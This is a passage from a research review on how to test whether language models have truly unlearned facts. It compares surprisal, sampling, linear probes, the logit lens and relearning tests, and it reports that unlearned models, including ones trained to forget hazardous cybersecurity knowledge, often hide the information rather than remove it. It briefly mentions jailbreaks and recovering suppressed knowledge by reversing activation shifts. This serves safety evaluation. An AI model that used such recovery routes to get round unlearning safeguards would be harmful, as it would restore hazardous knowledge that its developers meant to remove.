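Some candidates looked adequate to Yang and Yeung on the trained wordings but still retained too much of the knowledge. On held-out paraphrases, their loss was 2.82 nats below the never-learned level (95% interval 2.48 to 3.16), which makes the forgotten answer about 17 times as probable as it would be for a model that had never learned it.

Yang and Yeung's result is the opposite of Kaleem's, although Kaleem calls it "the same phenomenon" as his own. Both papers report a number below the never-learned level, but Kaleem reports log-probability and Yang and Yeung report negative log-likelihood, which has the opposite sign. In terms of surprisal, Kaleem's result is above the never-learned level and Yang and Yeung's is below it.

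| | Kaleem, NPO on GPT-2 Small | Yang and Yeung |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity reported | Log-probability | Negative log-likelihood |
| Change from the never-learned level | 24 to 27 nats lower | 2.82 nats lower |
| Change in surprisal | 24 to 27 nats higher | 2.82 nats lower |
| The forgotten answer is | Too improbable | Too probable |
| Most direct interpretation | Over-suppression or damage | Remaining knowledge |

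The two results are compatible because methods that work through the loss mainly affect the wordings they train on. Yang and Yeung saw both effects. In a comparison across 32 settings, gradient ascent and NPO pushed the loss on forgotten facts far above the reference's. In the larger set of candidates, the screen excluded 77% to 87% of those made by loss-based methods because, on paraphrases, they still showed knowledge of facts they were meant to forget.

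Averaging the loss over both kinds of wording could be misleading. If a candidate's loss is 3 nats above the never-learned level on the trained wording and 3 nats below it on a paraphrase, the average equals the never-learned level even though neither loss does. Reporting only the absolute distance from that level has a similar drawback. The distance is 3 nats in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the loss is above the level, which indicates an effect of the unlearning treatment, or below it, which indicates remaining knowledge.

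General damage can also reverse the sign of the difference in surprisal. Suppose a never-taught model has a surprisal of 9 nats on an invented fact, that Corin Aldwey painted the sign of the Heron Inn. An unlearned model still partly knows the painter's name, which lowers its surprisal by 7 nats, but unlearning has added 16 nats to every answer of this type. Its surprisal on the name is therefore 9 + 16 − 7 = 18 nats. This is 9 nats higher than the never-taught model's, so the fact looks over-suppressed. The remaining knowledge shows up only in a comparison with the unlearned model's own surprisal on similar facts it never learned, which is 25 nats, or 7 nats higher than its surprisal on the painter's name.

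The last column of Kaleem's table gives that second comparison. In all 11 models, the forgotten cities were more surprising than the cities of people no model had been taught about, so these averages show no sign of Yang and Yeung's effect. Accuracy on paraphrases was also close to the never-taught level. One possible reason is that Kaleem's answers all come from the same small set of city names, so training against a city in one wording may carry over more easily to other wordings.

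### Three classes and no reference

Both studies used models that the experimenters had trained themselves. An outside auditor will often have only the finished model, a list of questions, and perhaps some examples whose status is known. *SVELA at EVALITA 2026* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition close to this situation. EVALITA is an evaluation campaign for Italian language technology, and SVELA stands for Selective Verification of Erasure from LLM Answers. Teams had to decide whether a model had retained a fact, had been made to forget it, or had never trained on it.

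The facts came from FAME, a dataset of fictional actors and directors that Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues (2025) created to test unlearning. Each person has 20 facts, such as a birthplace, a first film and an email address. SVELA used 800 of these people, in Italian, Spanish, French and German. The organisers trained Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the facts and then applied five unlearning methods. In one version of the task, all of a person's facts were in the same class. In the other, a model might retain someone's career but forget their phone number.

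Teams received 912 labelled questions for each version and submitted code, which the organisers ran on models the teams hadn't seen. Eight teams registered and four described their systems:

- Saha (2026), in *priyam_saha17 at SVELA*, combined the model's final-layer activations with measures of its confidence.
- Munis, Sabato and colleagues, in *MALTO at SVELA*, used attention patterns, changes between layers, and confidence.
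- Yassine, Ibrahim and Cagliero (2026), in *Ita-Lib at SVELA*, used activations from the last four layers, and entered only the version with whole people.
- Berta and Cerquitelli, in *Eraserhead at SVELA*, used only logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

The last of these is the closest to a surprisal test, but it doesn't measure the surprisal of the true answer. Berta and Cerquitelli let the model answer each question and summarized the logits at every step by their average, spread, extremes and entropy. They then trained a standard classifier to sort these summaries into the three classes. The method therefore measures how confident a model is in its own answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. Yassine and colleagues describe the labelled data as containing names, topics and questions but no answers, so a team could not have scored the true answers directly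 from the data.

### What guessing would score

The organisers ranked systems by macro-F1. For each class, precision is the share of a system's labels for that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class that the system finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three classes' F1 scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. This matters because 64% of the facts were retained, 16% forgotten and 20% never used.

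The chance score on this measure depends on the class sizes and how often a guesser picks each class, so 0.33 isn't necessarily chance in a three-way task with unequal classes. If a class makes up a share p of the facts and a guesser picks it at random a share q of the time, then in a large test precision will be p and recall will be q, so F1 is 2pq/(p + q). The table gives three ways of guessing.

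| Guessing rule | Retained F1 | Forgotten F1 | Never-used F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "retained" | 0.78 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Each class equally often | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| In proportion to the classes | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.333 |

Under the third rule q equals p, so F1 for each class is p. The three shares add up to 1, so macro-F1 is one third whatever the balance of classes. No other guessing rates give a higher expected score in a large test. A system therefore has to score above one third to show it has learned anything about the facts, because a guesser can reach one third by knowing only how common each class is.

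| System | Whole people, 1B | Whole people, 3B | Single facts, 1B | Single facts, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations and confidence (Saha's) | 0.343 | 0.356 | 0.335 | 0.334 |
| Attention, layer changes and confidence | 0.336 | 0.353 | 0.323 | 0.332 |
| Activations only | 0.318 | 0.311 | – | – |
| Logit statistics | 0.318 | 0.328 | 0.288 | 0.284 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.281 | 0.285 | 0.265 | 0.271 |
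| Guessing in proportion | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The logit system's macro-F1 was below one third in all four columns. Berta and Cerquitelli cite its gains of 0.013 to 0.043 over the organisers' baseline as evidence that logits capture meaningful differences between the classes. But much of that gain could come from choosing the two rarer classes more often, which raises macro-F1 even if the choices are random.

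The baseline was weak. It was a classifier trained on 40 numbers, each the average logit over the whole vocabulary at one step. Adding the same number to every logit changes this average but not the probabilities, so the baseline did not directly measure confidence or surprisal. For single facts, its F1 on the retained class was 0.775 to 0.778, almost the same as the score for always answering "retained".

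The same arithmetic casts doubt on the organisers' conclusion that retained knowledge was comparatively easy to detect. Every system had its highest F1 on the retained class, but none reached 0.78, the score from answering "retained" every time. For Yassine and colleagues' system, precision on the 1B models was about 0.64 for "retained", 0.15 for "forgotten" and 0.19 for "never used". Those figures almost match the shares of the three classes, so knowing the system's label barely changed the odds of each class.

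Saha's winning system may have found a weak signal. On whole people in the 3B models, it scored above 0.35 for all five unlearning methods. Its best result was for preference optimisation, which trains a model to reply that it doesn't know the answer. When the system labelled a fact "forgotten" in that case, it was right 26% of the time, compared with 16% for guessing, but it found only 15% of the forgotten facts. The five scores are based on the same people and training data, so they aren't five independent successes.

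### Near-perfect scores on familiar names

During development, Saha's system was almost perfect at classifying each person as a whole. On the official test, which used different people, its score fell to about 0.35. Saha had divided the labelled questions at random, so questions about the same person could appear in both the training and validation data. If one question about Santino Lucarelli was labelled "forgotten" in training, the classifier could learn to give that label to any question containing his name, without detecting anything about what the language model knew.

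Munis and colleagues split their data both at random and by person. Their main classifier's score dropped steeply when all of a person's questions were kept together in either the training set or the test set. Yassine and colleagues used this kind of split from the start to avoid inflated scores. An auditor who trains a classifier on labelled examples should do the same, since a random split can make an uninformative test look excellent.

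Munis and colleagues also tested logit features alone on data split by person. For whole people in the 3B models, macro-F1 ranged from 0.20 to 0.42 depending on the unlearning method, and logits alone scored higher than the full set of features for four of the five methods. These figures come from a tenth of the 912 labelled questions, so chance may explain much of the variation, but they don't rule out a better logit test.

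### Labels that record treatment

SVELA labels a fact "forgotten" if the organisers applied an unlearning method to it, whether or not the model forgot it. In the FAME experiments that the task is based on, gradient ascent left the 3B model almost unchanged. Its answers about people it was meant to forget had a BLEU score, which measures word overlap with the correct answers, of 49.7, compared with 49.2 before unlearning and 50.1 for retained people. A perfect detector of knowledge would classify those facts as retained, which SVELA would score as an error.

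The low scores in the competition therefore can't show that unlearning worked, or that loss on the true answer would have failed to separate the classes. The FAME paper reports a membership-inference attack on similar models but doesn't describe it in detail. The attack scored close to 0.5 on the retrained reference and far higher on most unlearned models. The table shows results for the 1B models after unlearning that targeted whole people.

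| Model | BLEU, retained | BLEU, forgotten | BLEU, unseen | Membership score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 80.5 | 79.5 | 29.0 | 0.935 |
| Retrained reference | 86.3 | 29.2 | 28.6 | 0.499 |
| Further training on retained facts | 92.5 | 81.7 | 29.5 | 0.944 |
| Gradient ascent | 36.3 | 34.7 | 24.4 | 0.557 |
| Gradient difference | 91.1 | 63.8 | 29.3 | 0.871 |
| KL minimisation | 75.2 | 38.1 | 28.5 | 0.844 |
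| Preference optimisation | 92.3 | 0.10 | 19.7 | 0.911 |

Similar membership scores in this table have different causes. After further training on the retained facts alone, the model still answered questions about the forgotten people as well as it had before, so its score of 0.944 reflects remaining knowledge. After preference optimisation, the answers shared almost no words with the correct ones, but the score was still 0.911, probably because the model's refusals revealed the unlearning treatment. Gradient ascent came closest to the reference's membership score, but only by damaging the model so badly that its answers about retained people were nearly as bad as those about forgotten ones.

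FAME includes a question about the birth date of a fictional person, Monica Hughes, who was born on 21 March 1987. The retrained reference model, which was never trained on facts about her, confidently gave a date in July 1984. The model trained by preference optimisation replied that it wasn't well versed in the subject, and Savelli and colleagues call this kind of refusal a telltale sign that a model was previously trained on facts about the person. The model trained by KL minimisation, which raises loss on the forgotten facts while holding other predictions steady, gave 18 January 1987. Savelli and colleagues count this as successful unlearning because the full date is wrong, even though the year is right. The correct year could be a lucky guess or a remnant of the fact, and one answer isn't enough to tell which. A better test would be to compare the surprisal of "1987" with that of other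 years, both for Hughes and for many people who weren't in the model's training data.

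## Where can a model keep information that surprisal does not show?

A surprisal test scores particular words at a model's output, so it can miss a fact that the model would give in other words, as Yang and Yeung found with paraphrases. It can also miss a fact that the middle layers still carry, or one that stays in the weights and comes back after a little more training. Finding these facts takes different tests, which don't always agree.

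### Another language

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, translated TOFU's questions about invented authors into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, and also made versions of the Hindi and Chinese in Latin letters. Bilingual reviewers checked 400 examples in each version and accepted 93% to 99% of them. For a case study in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), Lizzo and Heck used this benchmark, cTOFU, to make a model unlearn a tenth of the invented authors in one language and test it in the others.

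The table gives their results for Llama 3 with UNLEARN, a method that finds the weight changes that encode a set of facts and subtracts them. The figures are p-values from TOFU's forget quality test, and the authors count any value above 0.1 as a pass.

| Language of the test | Before unlearning | Unlearned in English | Unlearned in Hindi script |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.257 | 0.002 |
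| Spanish | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.197 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Italian | 9 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.249 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Hindi, Latin letters | 8 × 10⁻¹² | 0.174 | 0.090 |
| Hindi script | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.040 | 0.154 |

Unlearning in English carried over to Spanish, Italian and romanized Hindi, but the model narrowly failed the test in Hindi script, where the p-value had been about 10⁻¹⁶ before unlearning. Unlearning in Hindi script carried over much less well, and the model passed only in that script.

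A low p-value here means only that the model's truth ratios differ from the reference's. Remaining knowledge can cause that difference, but so can damage to the model. After unlearning in English, the model's general usefulness fell by 3% in English but by 31% in Hindi script, so damage may explain some of the failure there. Comparing the surprisal of true and never-learned answers in Hindi would help separate damage from remaining knowledge.

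Lizzo and Heck first described the test as a comparison with the original model, but their later paper describes a comparison with a model trained only on the retained authors. Only the second description fits the results, because comparing the original model with itself would give a p-value of 1, and the original model scores about 10⁻¹⁵.

It's less clear whether the common loss-based methods have the same weakness, because none of the six other methods in the first study, including gradient ascent and NPO, passed the test on Llama 3 even when both unlearning and testing were in English. After NPO in English, the p-value in Spanish was 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, but the model's usefulness in Spanish had also dropped from 0.59 to 0.09.

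To explain the partial transfer, Lizzo and Heck split the weight changes that encode the facts into a part that all the languages share and a smaller part for each language. Subtracting the shared part made the model forget in every language, while subtracting one language's own part mainly affected that language. Unlearning in several languages at once also improved the results in each language they had left out.

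A loss test could detect this kind of leftover knowledge, because forget quality is computed from token probabilities. The auditor would have to score the answers in each language against a baseline for that language.

### Questions that take more than one step

A model may also fail a direct question about a fact but still use the fact to answer a different question. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested this with three models, six unlearning methods and six patterns of reasoning. They took facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books and used GPT-4o to combine them into questions that don't mention the connecting fact. For example, a model that has learned that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France is asked on which continent he held citizenship.

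They measured the share of a model's original accuracy that unlearning removed:

accuracy lost = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before)

The table gives this share for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as a percentage. The task-vector method subtracts the weight change that learning the facts produces.

| Type of question | NPO | Task vectors | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 71.9 | 59.0 | 22.0 |
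| Chain of two facts | 60.6 | 63.5 | 33.0 |
| Ruling out the alternatives | 31.4 | 34.9 | 81.3 |
| Reasoning back from a false consequence | 26.8 | 27.6 | 10.6 |

The task-vector method removed about 60% of the model's accuracy on direct questions and simple chains, but less than half as much on questions that require reasoning backwards. Testing only the first two kinds would therefore overstate how much it removed. The pattern depends on the method. RMU did most of its damage on questions that require ruling out alternatives, and NPO affected those questions much less.

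The experiment can't show how much of the knowledge survived, so 27.6% doesn't establish that nearly three quarters of it did. The facts are real, and there was no model that had never been taught them to compare with. Such a model might still guess Europe from Louis Joseph's name, and a question that rules out alternatives gives away part of the answer. Accuracy also changed for reasons other than forgetting. One method, which shifts the model's attention away from key tokens, raised accuracy on one type of question by 55% of its original value.

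Guessing adds little surprisal on questions like these, which have few possible answers. An even guess among seven continents has a surprisal of 2.8 bits, compared with 7.6 bits for a guess among 195 countries. A model that knew nothing about Louis Joseph's citizenship would therefore have barely higher surprisal on "Europe" than a model that knew it.

### Many samples instead of one

Many evaluations look only at the output a model produces when it picks the likeliest token at every step. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, instead drew 200 answers to each TOFU question from the model's own probabilities, and used a second model to judge whether each one implied the correct answer. Their measure is the chance that at least one of k samples gives the answer away. If c of the n samples for a question do so, the estimate is

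leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n all miss. The table gives averages over the forgotten questions for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

| Model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained reference | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
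| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude from the rise across each row that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget. But the retrained reference, which was never trained on these authors, also reached 0.622 with 128 samples. With that many tries, a model can correctly guess many answers about a novelist's genre or birthplace. The gap between NPO and the reference is the evidence of remaining knowledge, and it grows from 0.04 with one sample to 0.12 with 128.

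Another example, from the tests on news articles, is a question about which number replaced 666 on a bus route to Hel, in Poland. The answer is 669. The retrained model's most likely output was a meaningless string of codes, but at least one of its 64 samples gave the right number.

BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO, scored below the reference. So did RULE, the paper's own method, which samples the model repeatedly during unlearning and adds any revealing answers to the forget set. The paper treats RULE's score of 0.041 as a success, which it is for keeping a secret, but by the definition of unlearning it is over-suppression.

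An answer's surprisal and its chance of appearing in samples both depend on its probability. If an answer has probability p, it appears at least once in k samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. An answer with a probability of 1% has a surprisal of 6.6 bits and a 72% chance of appearing in 128 samples.

Sampling has an advantage when there are many ways to phrase an answer. Suppose the model spreads that 1% evenly over 50 wordings. Each wording then has a surprisal of 12.3 bits, so a test that scores only one of them makes the fact look much less accessible than it is.

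The averages also do not show how much the chance of a revealing answer varies between questions. If every question had NPO's average 21% chance, eight samples would reveal 84% of the facts. They revealed only 48%, so the model must give some answers often and others almost never.

Qian and colleagues also tried sampling, which recovered 49% of the direct answers and 59% of the multi-step answers that Llama had stopped giving after NPO. Without a comparison to a model that was never taught the material, there's no way to tell how many of these were guesses.

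### Linear probes and the logit lens

Other tests examine the network's activations. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each block adds its result to this list. The last stage converts the final list into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a fact from those numbers. If h is the list of activations at one layer, the probe's score for a city c is

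score(c) = w_c · h + b_c

where the weights w_c and the constant b_c come from training on examples with known answers. The probe picks the city with the highest score. If it is right much more often than chance for people outside its training examples, the activations carry information about the city. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cautions that a probe may learn the link between inputs and answers itself, instead of finding it in the model. Keeping the probe simple makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Kaleem took the further precaution of never scoring a person with a probe that had trained on prompts about that person.

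The logit lens needs no training. As *What do your logits know?* (2026) explains, it takes the residual stream after a middle block and applies the model's own final stage, as though the remaining blocks added nothing. In Kaleem's version, the probability of a token at block ℓ is

p_ℓ(token) = softmax(U · norm(h_ℓ))

where norm is the model's final normalisation step, U is the matrix that turns activations into token scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. Minus the logarithm of p_ℓ is the surprisal the token would have if the model stopped there. The lens is in effect a surprisal test that an auditor can run at any depth. A refinement called the tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer. Kaleem used the plain version so that nothing fitted to the data could produce the result.

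Both tools detected the suppressed models, whose lower blocks Kaleem had frozen. The lens readings in the frozen blocks were identical to those in the model that still knew the birth cities, and the answer disappeared only in the trained blocks at the top. The highest lens reading in the middle layers separated suppressed models from never-taught ones with an AUROC of 0.98 to 1.00 in GPT-2 Small and 0.88 to 0.99 in Qwen3.

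Probes could still detect the cities after the last block, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89 across the two models. So the top blocks had made the true city very improbable without removing it from the activations.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) demonstrates, in a small artificial network, one way a model can keep information that its output doesn't show. The network's output units return zero whenever their input is negative. As an invented example, suppose a unit's input is 3 when some feature is present and 1 when it's absent. If training lowers both inputs by 5, they become −2 and −4, so the output is zero either way, but the input still differs depending on whether the feature is present. The paper does not claim that unlearning in language models works this way.

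*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026), a larger survey, used a different lens to measure how accessible the forgotten answer was inside 398 unlearned models. In 85% of them, the answer was more accessible than in a model trained only on the retained data. On a scale where that model scores 0 and the original model scores 1, the median was 0.69, so a typical unlearned model had moved less than a third of the way from 1 to 0. Models in which the answer was more accessible also tended to do worse on a separate test that transplants activations between models, with a correlation of −0.72.

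### Relearning as a measurement

Probes and lenses read activations, so they might miss a fact that remains in the weights but doesn't appear in the activations in a readable form. A relearning test briefly trains the model on some of the forgotten facts and checks whether it recovers others. If it recovers more of them than a model that never learned them would produce after the same training, the weights probably still held some information about them.

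Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set out the logic of this test. They began with a strict definition of removal. Consider whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If an unlearning method has removed the answer, the final weights should not be predictably different from what they would have been had the answer been the other year. In information theory, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero:

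I(unlearned weights; answer) = 0

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so they estimated it. They divided the forgotten facts at random into a training part and a test part, choosing facts that don't help anyone guess each other. After further training on the first part, they measured accuracy on the second:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after further training / accuracy of the original model after the same training

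Earlier studies counted how many training steps a model needed to relearn the forgotten facts. Deeb and Roger objected that this count had no reliable baseline and that training on the same facts could teach them to the model again.

One study tested Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on facts from its pretraining, such as the years of twentieth-century events. Three unlearning methods, including RMU and gradient difference, lowered its accuracy to different degrees while mostly preserving its other abilities. After further training, recovery rates were at least 88%, so most of the lost accuracy came from hiding the facts rather than removing them.

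The results differed for invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in a brief extra round of training are stored more superficially and are easier to remove. If so, experiments with invented facts, including Kaleem's and Yang and Yeung's, may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from pretraining.

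The birthdays did allow a check on the method. A model that had never learned any of them scored at most 31.2% on the test part, where random guessing among four options would score 25%. Knowing some birthdays therefore helped little with the others.

They also built a model much like Kaleem's suppressed ones. It learned the birthdays with the upper half of its layers frozen, then unlearned them with the lower half frozen. Its accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and further training on some of them brought accuracy on the others back up to 83%. The test can therefore detect knowledge that must still be in the lower layers.

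Later work controls for each model's accuracy right after unlearning. If one model scores 10% at that point and another scores 40%, the size of the later rise in accuracy doesn't show which kept more knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares methods at checkpoints where their accuracy on the forgotten facts is almost the same.

### When probes and relearning disagree

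Kaleem ran a relearning test on the same models he used for the probes and the lens. He trained each model on half of the forgotten people and measured how much its accuracy rose on the other half, compared with training on people no model had been taught about. He first checked that this test could identify the suppressed models, then applied all three measures to ordinary unlearning methods. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen3 against a never-taught model, where 0.5 means no difference and higher scores mean stronger signs of the fact.

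| Measure | Suppressed models | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last block | 0.83 to 0.88 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.88 to 0.99 | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning gain | 0.65 to 0.80 (both base models) | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.82 |

Kaleem concludes that the facts look removed when tested with probes, but that the models relearn them much faster than a never-taught model would learn them. With RMU, probes identified the right city 10% of the time, the same as in a never-taught model, but the relearning score was as high as any suppressed model's.

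The probes Kaleem reports may have found nothing because they read activations above the blocks that unlearning changed. His RMU run changed only parts of three blocks, about two thirds of the way through Qwen3, and left everything below them as it was in the model that knew the facts. The facts could still be intact in those lower layers, and the logit lens did find a partial trace in the middle layers.

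The evidence for NPO on Qwen3 is weaker than Kaleem's wording suggests. With 48 people in each group, an AUROC at chance level has a standard error of about 0.06, so scores of 0.58 to 0.61 are less than two standard errors above the chance level of 0.5. The last-block probes scored almost the same, 0.57 to 0.62, yet he treats one result as a sign that the facts remain and the other as a sign that they're gone.

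The contrast is much larger on his second scale, where a never-taught model scores 0 and the model that knows the facts scores 1. NPO scored 0.01 to 0.11 with probes placed three quarters of the way up the model and 0.70 to 0.84 on relearning. But a model that already names nearly every city presumably has little room to improve, so the two reference models may differ little on relearning. Kaleem warns that the scale is unstable in that case, and he had only one never-taught model for the relearning comparison.

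The GPT-2 Small results give somewhat better support. The two NPO runs scored 0.69 and 0.61 on relearning, and probes scored between 0.52 and 0.61 at every block tested.

### Stored facts or nearby weights?

Kaleem suggests that relearning may be fast because the weights are still close to those of the model that knew the facts, even when the facts can't be read from the activations. This could be an objection to the whole test, because fast relearning may show only that a model has a good starting point, not that it has stored the facts.

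Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* how much the starting weights matter. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and a never-taught model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the never-taught model's output probabilities on both languages, until the difference in outputs was close to zero. Finally, they trained a third model from random weights to copy the same outputs.

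All three models now behaved almost identically, so all would have passed a surprisal test on Korean. When Lee and colleagues trained them further on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the model that had never been taught it. The model that had started from random weights was about as slow as the never-taught one. The same thing happened with multiplication and division in models that had kept addition and subtraction. Even a perfect match with the reference's loss therefore does not show what the weights contain.

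For an ability such as reading Korean, it makes sense to distinguish stored knowledge from a good starting point for learning. Any model can learn Korean from enough Korean text, and a model that once read it well may need less. The distinction mostly disappears for arbitrary facts that the further training doesn't include. If a model trains on half of a list of invented birthdays and then gets the other half right, its weights must already have held the missing dates, possibly by being close to the old weights, because those dates can't be inferred from the new training data.

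How far a model's weights move during unlearning doesn't predict relearning well. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) compared 30 unlearned models and found a correlation of only −0.36 between this distance and how much of the forgotten material returned. The correlation weakened to −0.10 when they left out their own unlearning method. A measure of which weights had moved predicted relearning much better, with a correlation of −0.78.

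Their TOFU results also include a retrained reference model and further training on retained facts only. This training raised the RMU model's extraction strength from 0.105 to 0.412, while the reference model's went from 0.064 to 0.063. The extra training data contained none of the forgotten answers and did not help the reference model guess them.

The objection is stronger when a test trains on the same facts it then scores. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO quickly regained forgotten TOFU answers when trained on the forget set again, and a retrained model resisted relearning better than any unlearned one. The comparison with the retrained model is informative, but part of each model's gain is just learning from the forget set. For this reason, *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025)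 recommends that tests add as little new information to the model as possible.

Further training can also restore more than one fact at a time by undoing a general habit. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that, for all three methods it tested, text with a similar sentence structure caused more relearning than text on the same topic. This would make sense if unlearning had mainly suppressed a type of sentence. That would help explain why facts come back together, but not where the model gets their content.

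Controls can rule out some of these explanations. Testing a model that was never taught the test facts shows whether the extra training itself teaches them, as in Deeb and Roger's check with the birthdays. Testing a model that once learned a wrong answer shows whether any earlier training on a question speeds up later learning. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026), which studies models that keep learning while in use, included this second control. If any earlier training on the question were enough, models that had learned a wrong answer should have learned the right one faster than models without that history. They did slightly worse in all three replications, by 0.03 to 0.05 in probability.

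For NPO, the most important control would again be a model that was never taught the cities but has been through NPO, and no study described here includes it. Training that model on half of the people might reverse NPO's suppression of the true cities and make the other half's cities more likely too, although the model had never learned them. By Deeb and Roger's definition, this would still count as information in the weights, but unlearning would have put it there. RMU doesn't train on the probability of the answers, so this explanation fits its results less well.

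Slow relearning also doesn't prove removal, even with controls. Deeb and Roger point out that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on some facts might not bring back the rest. Other methods are designed to make further training harder, which could slow relearning without removing anything.

### What each measure can see

The measures differ in what they can detect and in how much access they need beyond a never-taught baseline.

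| Measure | Access needed | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of one wording | Output probabilities | An answer that is still likely in that wording | The same fact in other wordings or languages |
| Surprisal of paraphrases and translations | Output probabilities | Knowledge that unlearning left outside its training text | Facts that none of the tested prompts bring out |
| Repeated sampling | Many outputs | Answers spread over many wordings | Answers too rare to appear in the sample |
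| Logit lens | Activations and the final stage's weights | An answer that forms in the middle layers and fades later | Information in a form the final stage can't read |
| Linear probe | Activations and labelled examples | Information that a weighted sum can read at the chosen layer | Information at other layers or in a more complex form |
| Relearning test | Ability to train the model | Facts that return when the model trains on related ones | Facts hidden separately, or behind a defence against further training |

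## What has been found for hazardous knowledge itself?

Most of the comparisons with a never-taught model described so far used invented people and places, because training such a model is practical in that setting. For real virology or cybersecurity, researchers have mostly relied on exam questions, with no never-taught model to show how a model without the knowledge would score. A few groups have recently pretrained models without the sensitive text, and these are the closest thing to a retrained reference in those subjects.

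### The WMDP questions

The usual test is Li and colleagues' Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. Academics and technical consultants identified ways a language model might help with a biological, chemical or cyber attack, then wrote multiple-choice questions based on them. The questions are a proxy because they cover knowledge related to an attack, not the ability to carry one out. The benchmark includes 1,273 questions on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Each has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

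In their post announcing the WMDP benchmark, Li and colleagues reported that their unlearning method reduced scores on it to chance and left accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, almost unchanged. They also reported that jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safety training, couldn't extract the knowledge. They argued that an unlearned model is safer even when someone jailbreaks it, because the knowledge isn't there. But WMDP can be scored in more than one way, and a score at chance supports their argument only if the scoring method detects any knowledge left in the model.

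In the standard multiple-choice format, the prompt contains the question and four lettered options, and the examiner compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D. The answer is a single token with no biological content. A model that always answered A would score about 25%, whatever knowledge it retained.

An examiner can instead measure the average surprisal per token of each answer's text, given the question, and count the answer with the lowest average as the model's choice. This is called the cloze form if the prompt leaves out the list of options. The cloze form is harder because the model can't compare the options, and it doesn't work for questions with answers like "all of the above". Only the order of the four averages matters, so an answer can become far more surprising and still have the lowest average.

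Another weakness of the letter format is that some answers can be guessed without reading the question. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. They therefore made a harder set of 868 questions by dropping those whose answer three other language models could guess from the options alone, which removed almost a third of the exam. They also made a separate cloze set of 1,076 questions.

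Blind guessing scores 25%, but a model that knows no virology may do much better on the full exam by using shortcuts. If an unlearned model scores 25% in the letter format, it has probably lost more than knowledge, since it no longer benefits from those shortcuts.

### Twenty-three unlearned models

In a November 2026 study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared the two ways of marking by applying them to public models that other researchers had trained to forget cybersecurity text. They examined how each unlearning method had lowered accuracy and whether the facts remained, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

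The detailed figures here come from 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news account of the study. When the models answered by letter, some of them scored close to 25%. When the researchers removed the letters and compared the probabilities of the answer texts, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

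That count needs a baseline, because some correct answers are guesses. Suppose a model scores 50% before unlearning because it knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest, getting a quarter of those right (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2). A third of its correct answers are then guesses, and it will keep getting those questions right if unlearning changes what it knows but not how it guesses. "Most" could also mean anything from just over half to nearly all. Some of the 14 may therefore have lost a fair amount.

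The experiments inside the models are stronger evidence. For two of the methods, K-FADE and CUT, unlearning had shifted the models' activations on cybersecurity questions in one consistent direction. When the researchers cancelled that shift, the correct answer ranked first on 72–84% of questions, up from 32–47%. One direction, the same for every question, can't contain the answers to hundreds of different questions, so the models must still have had them.

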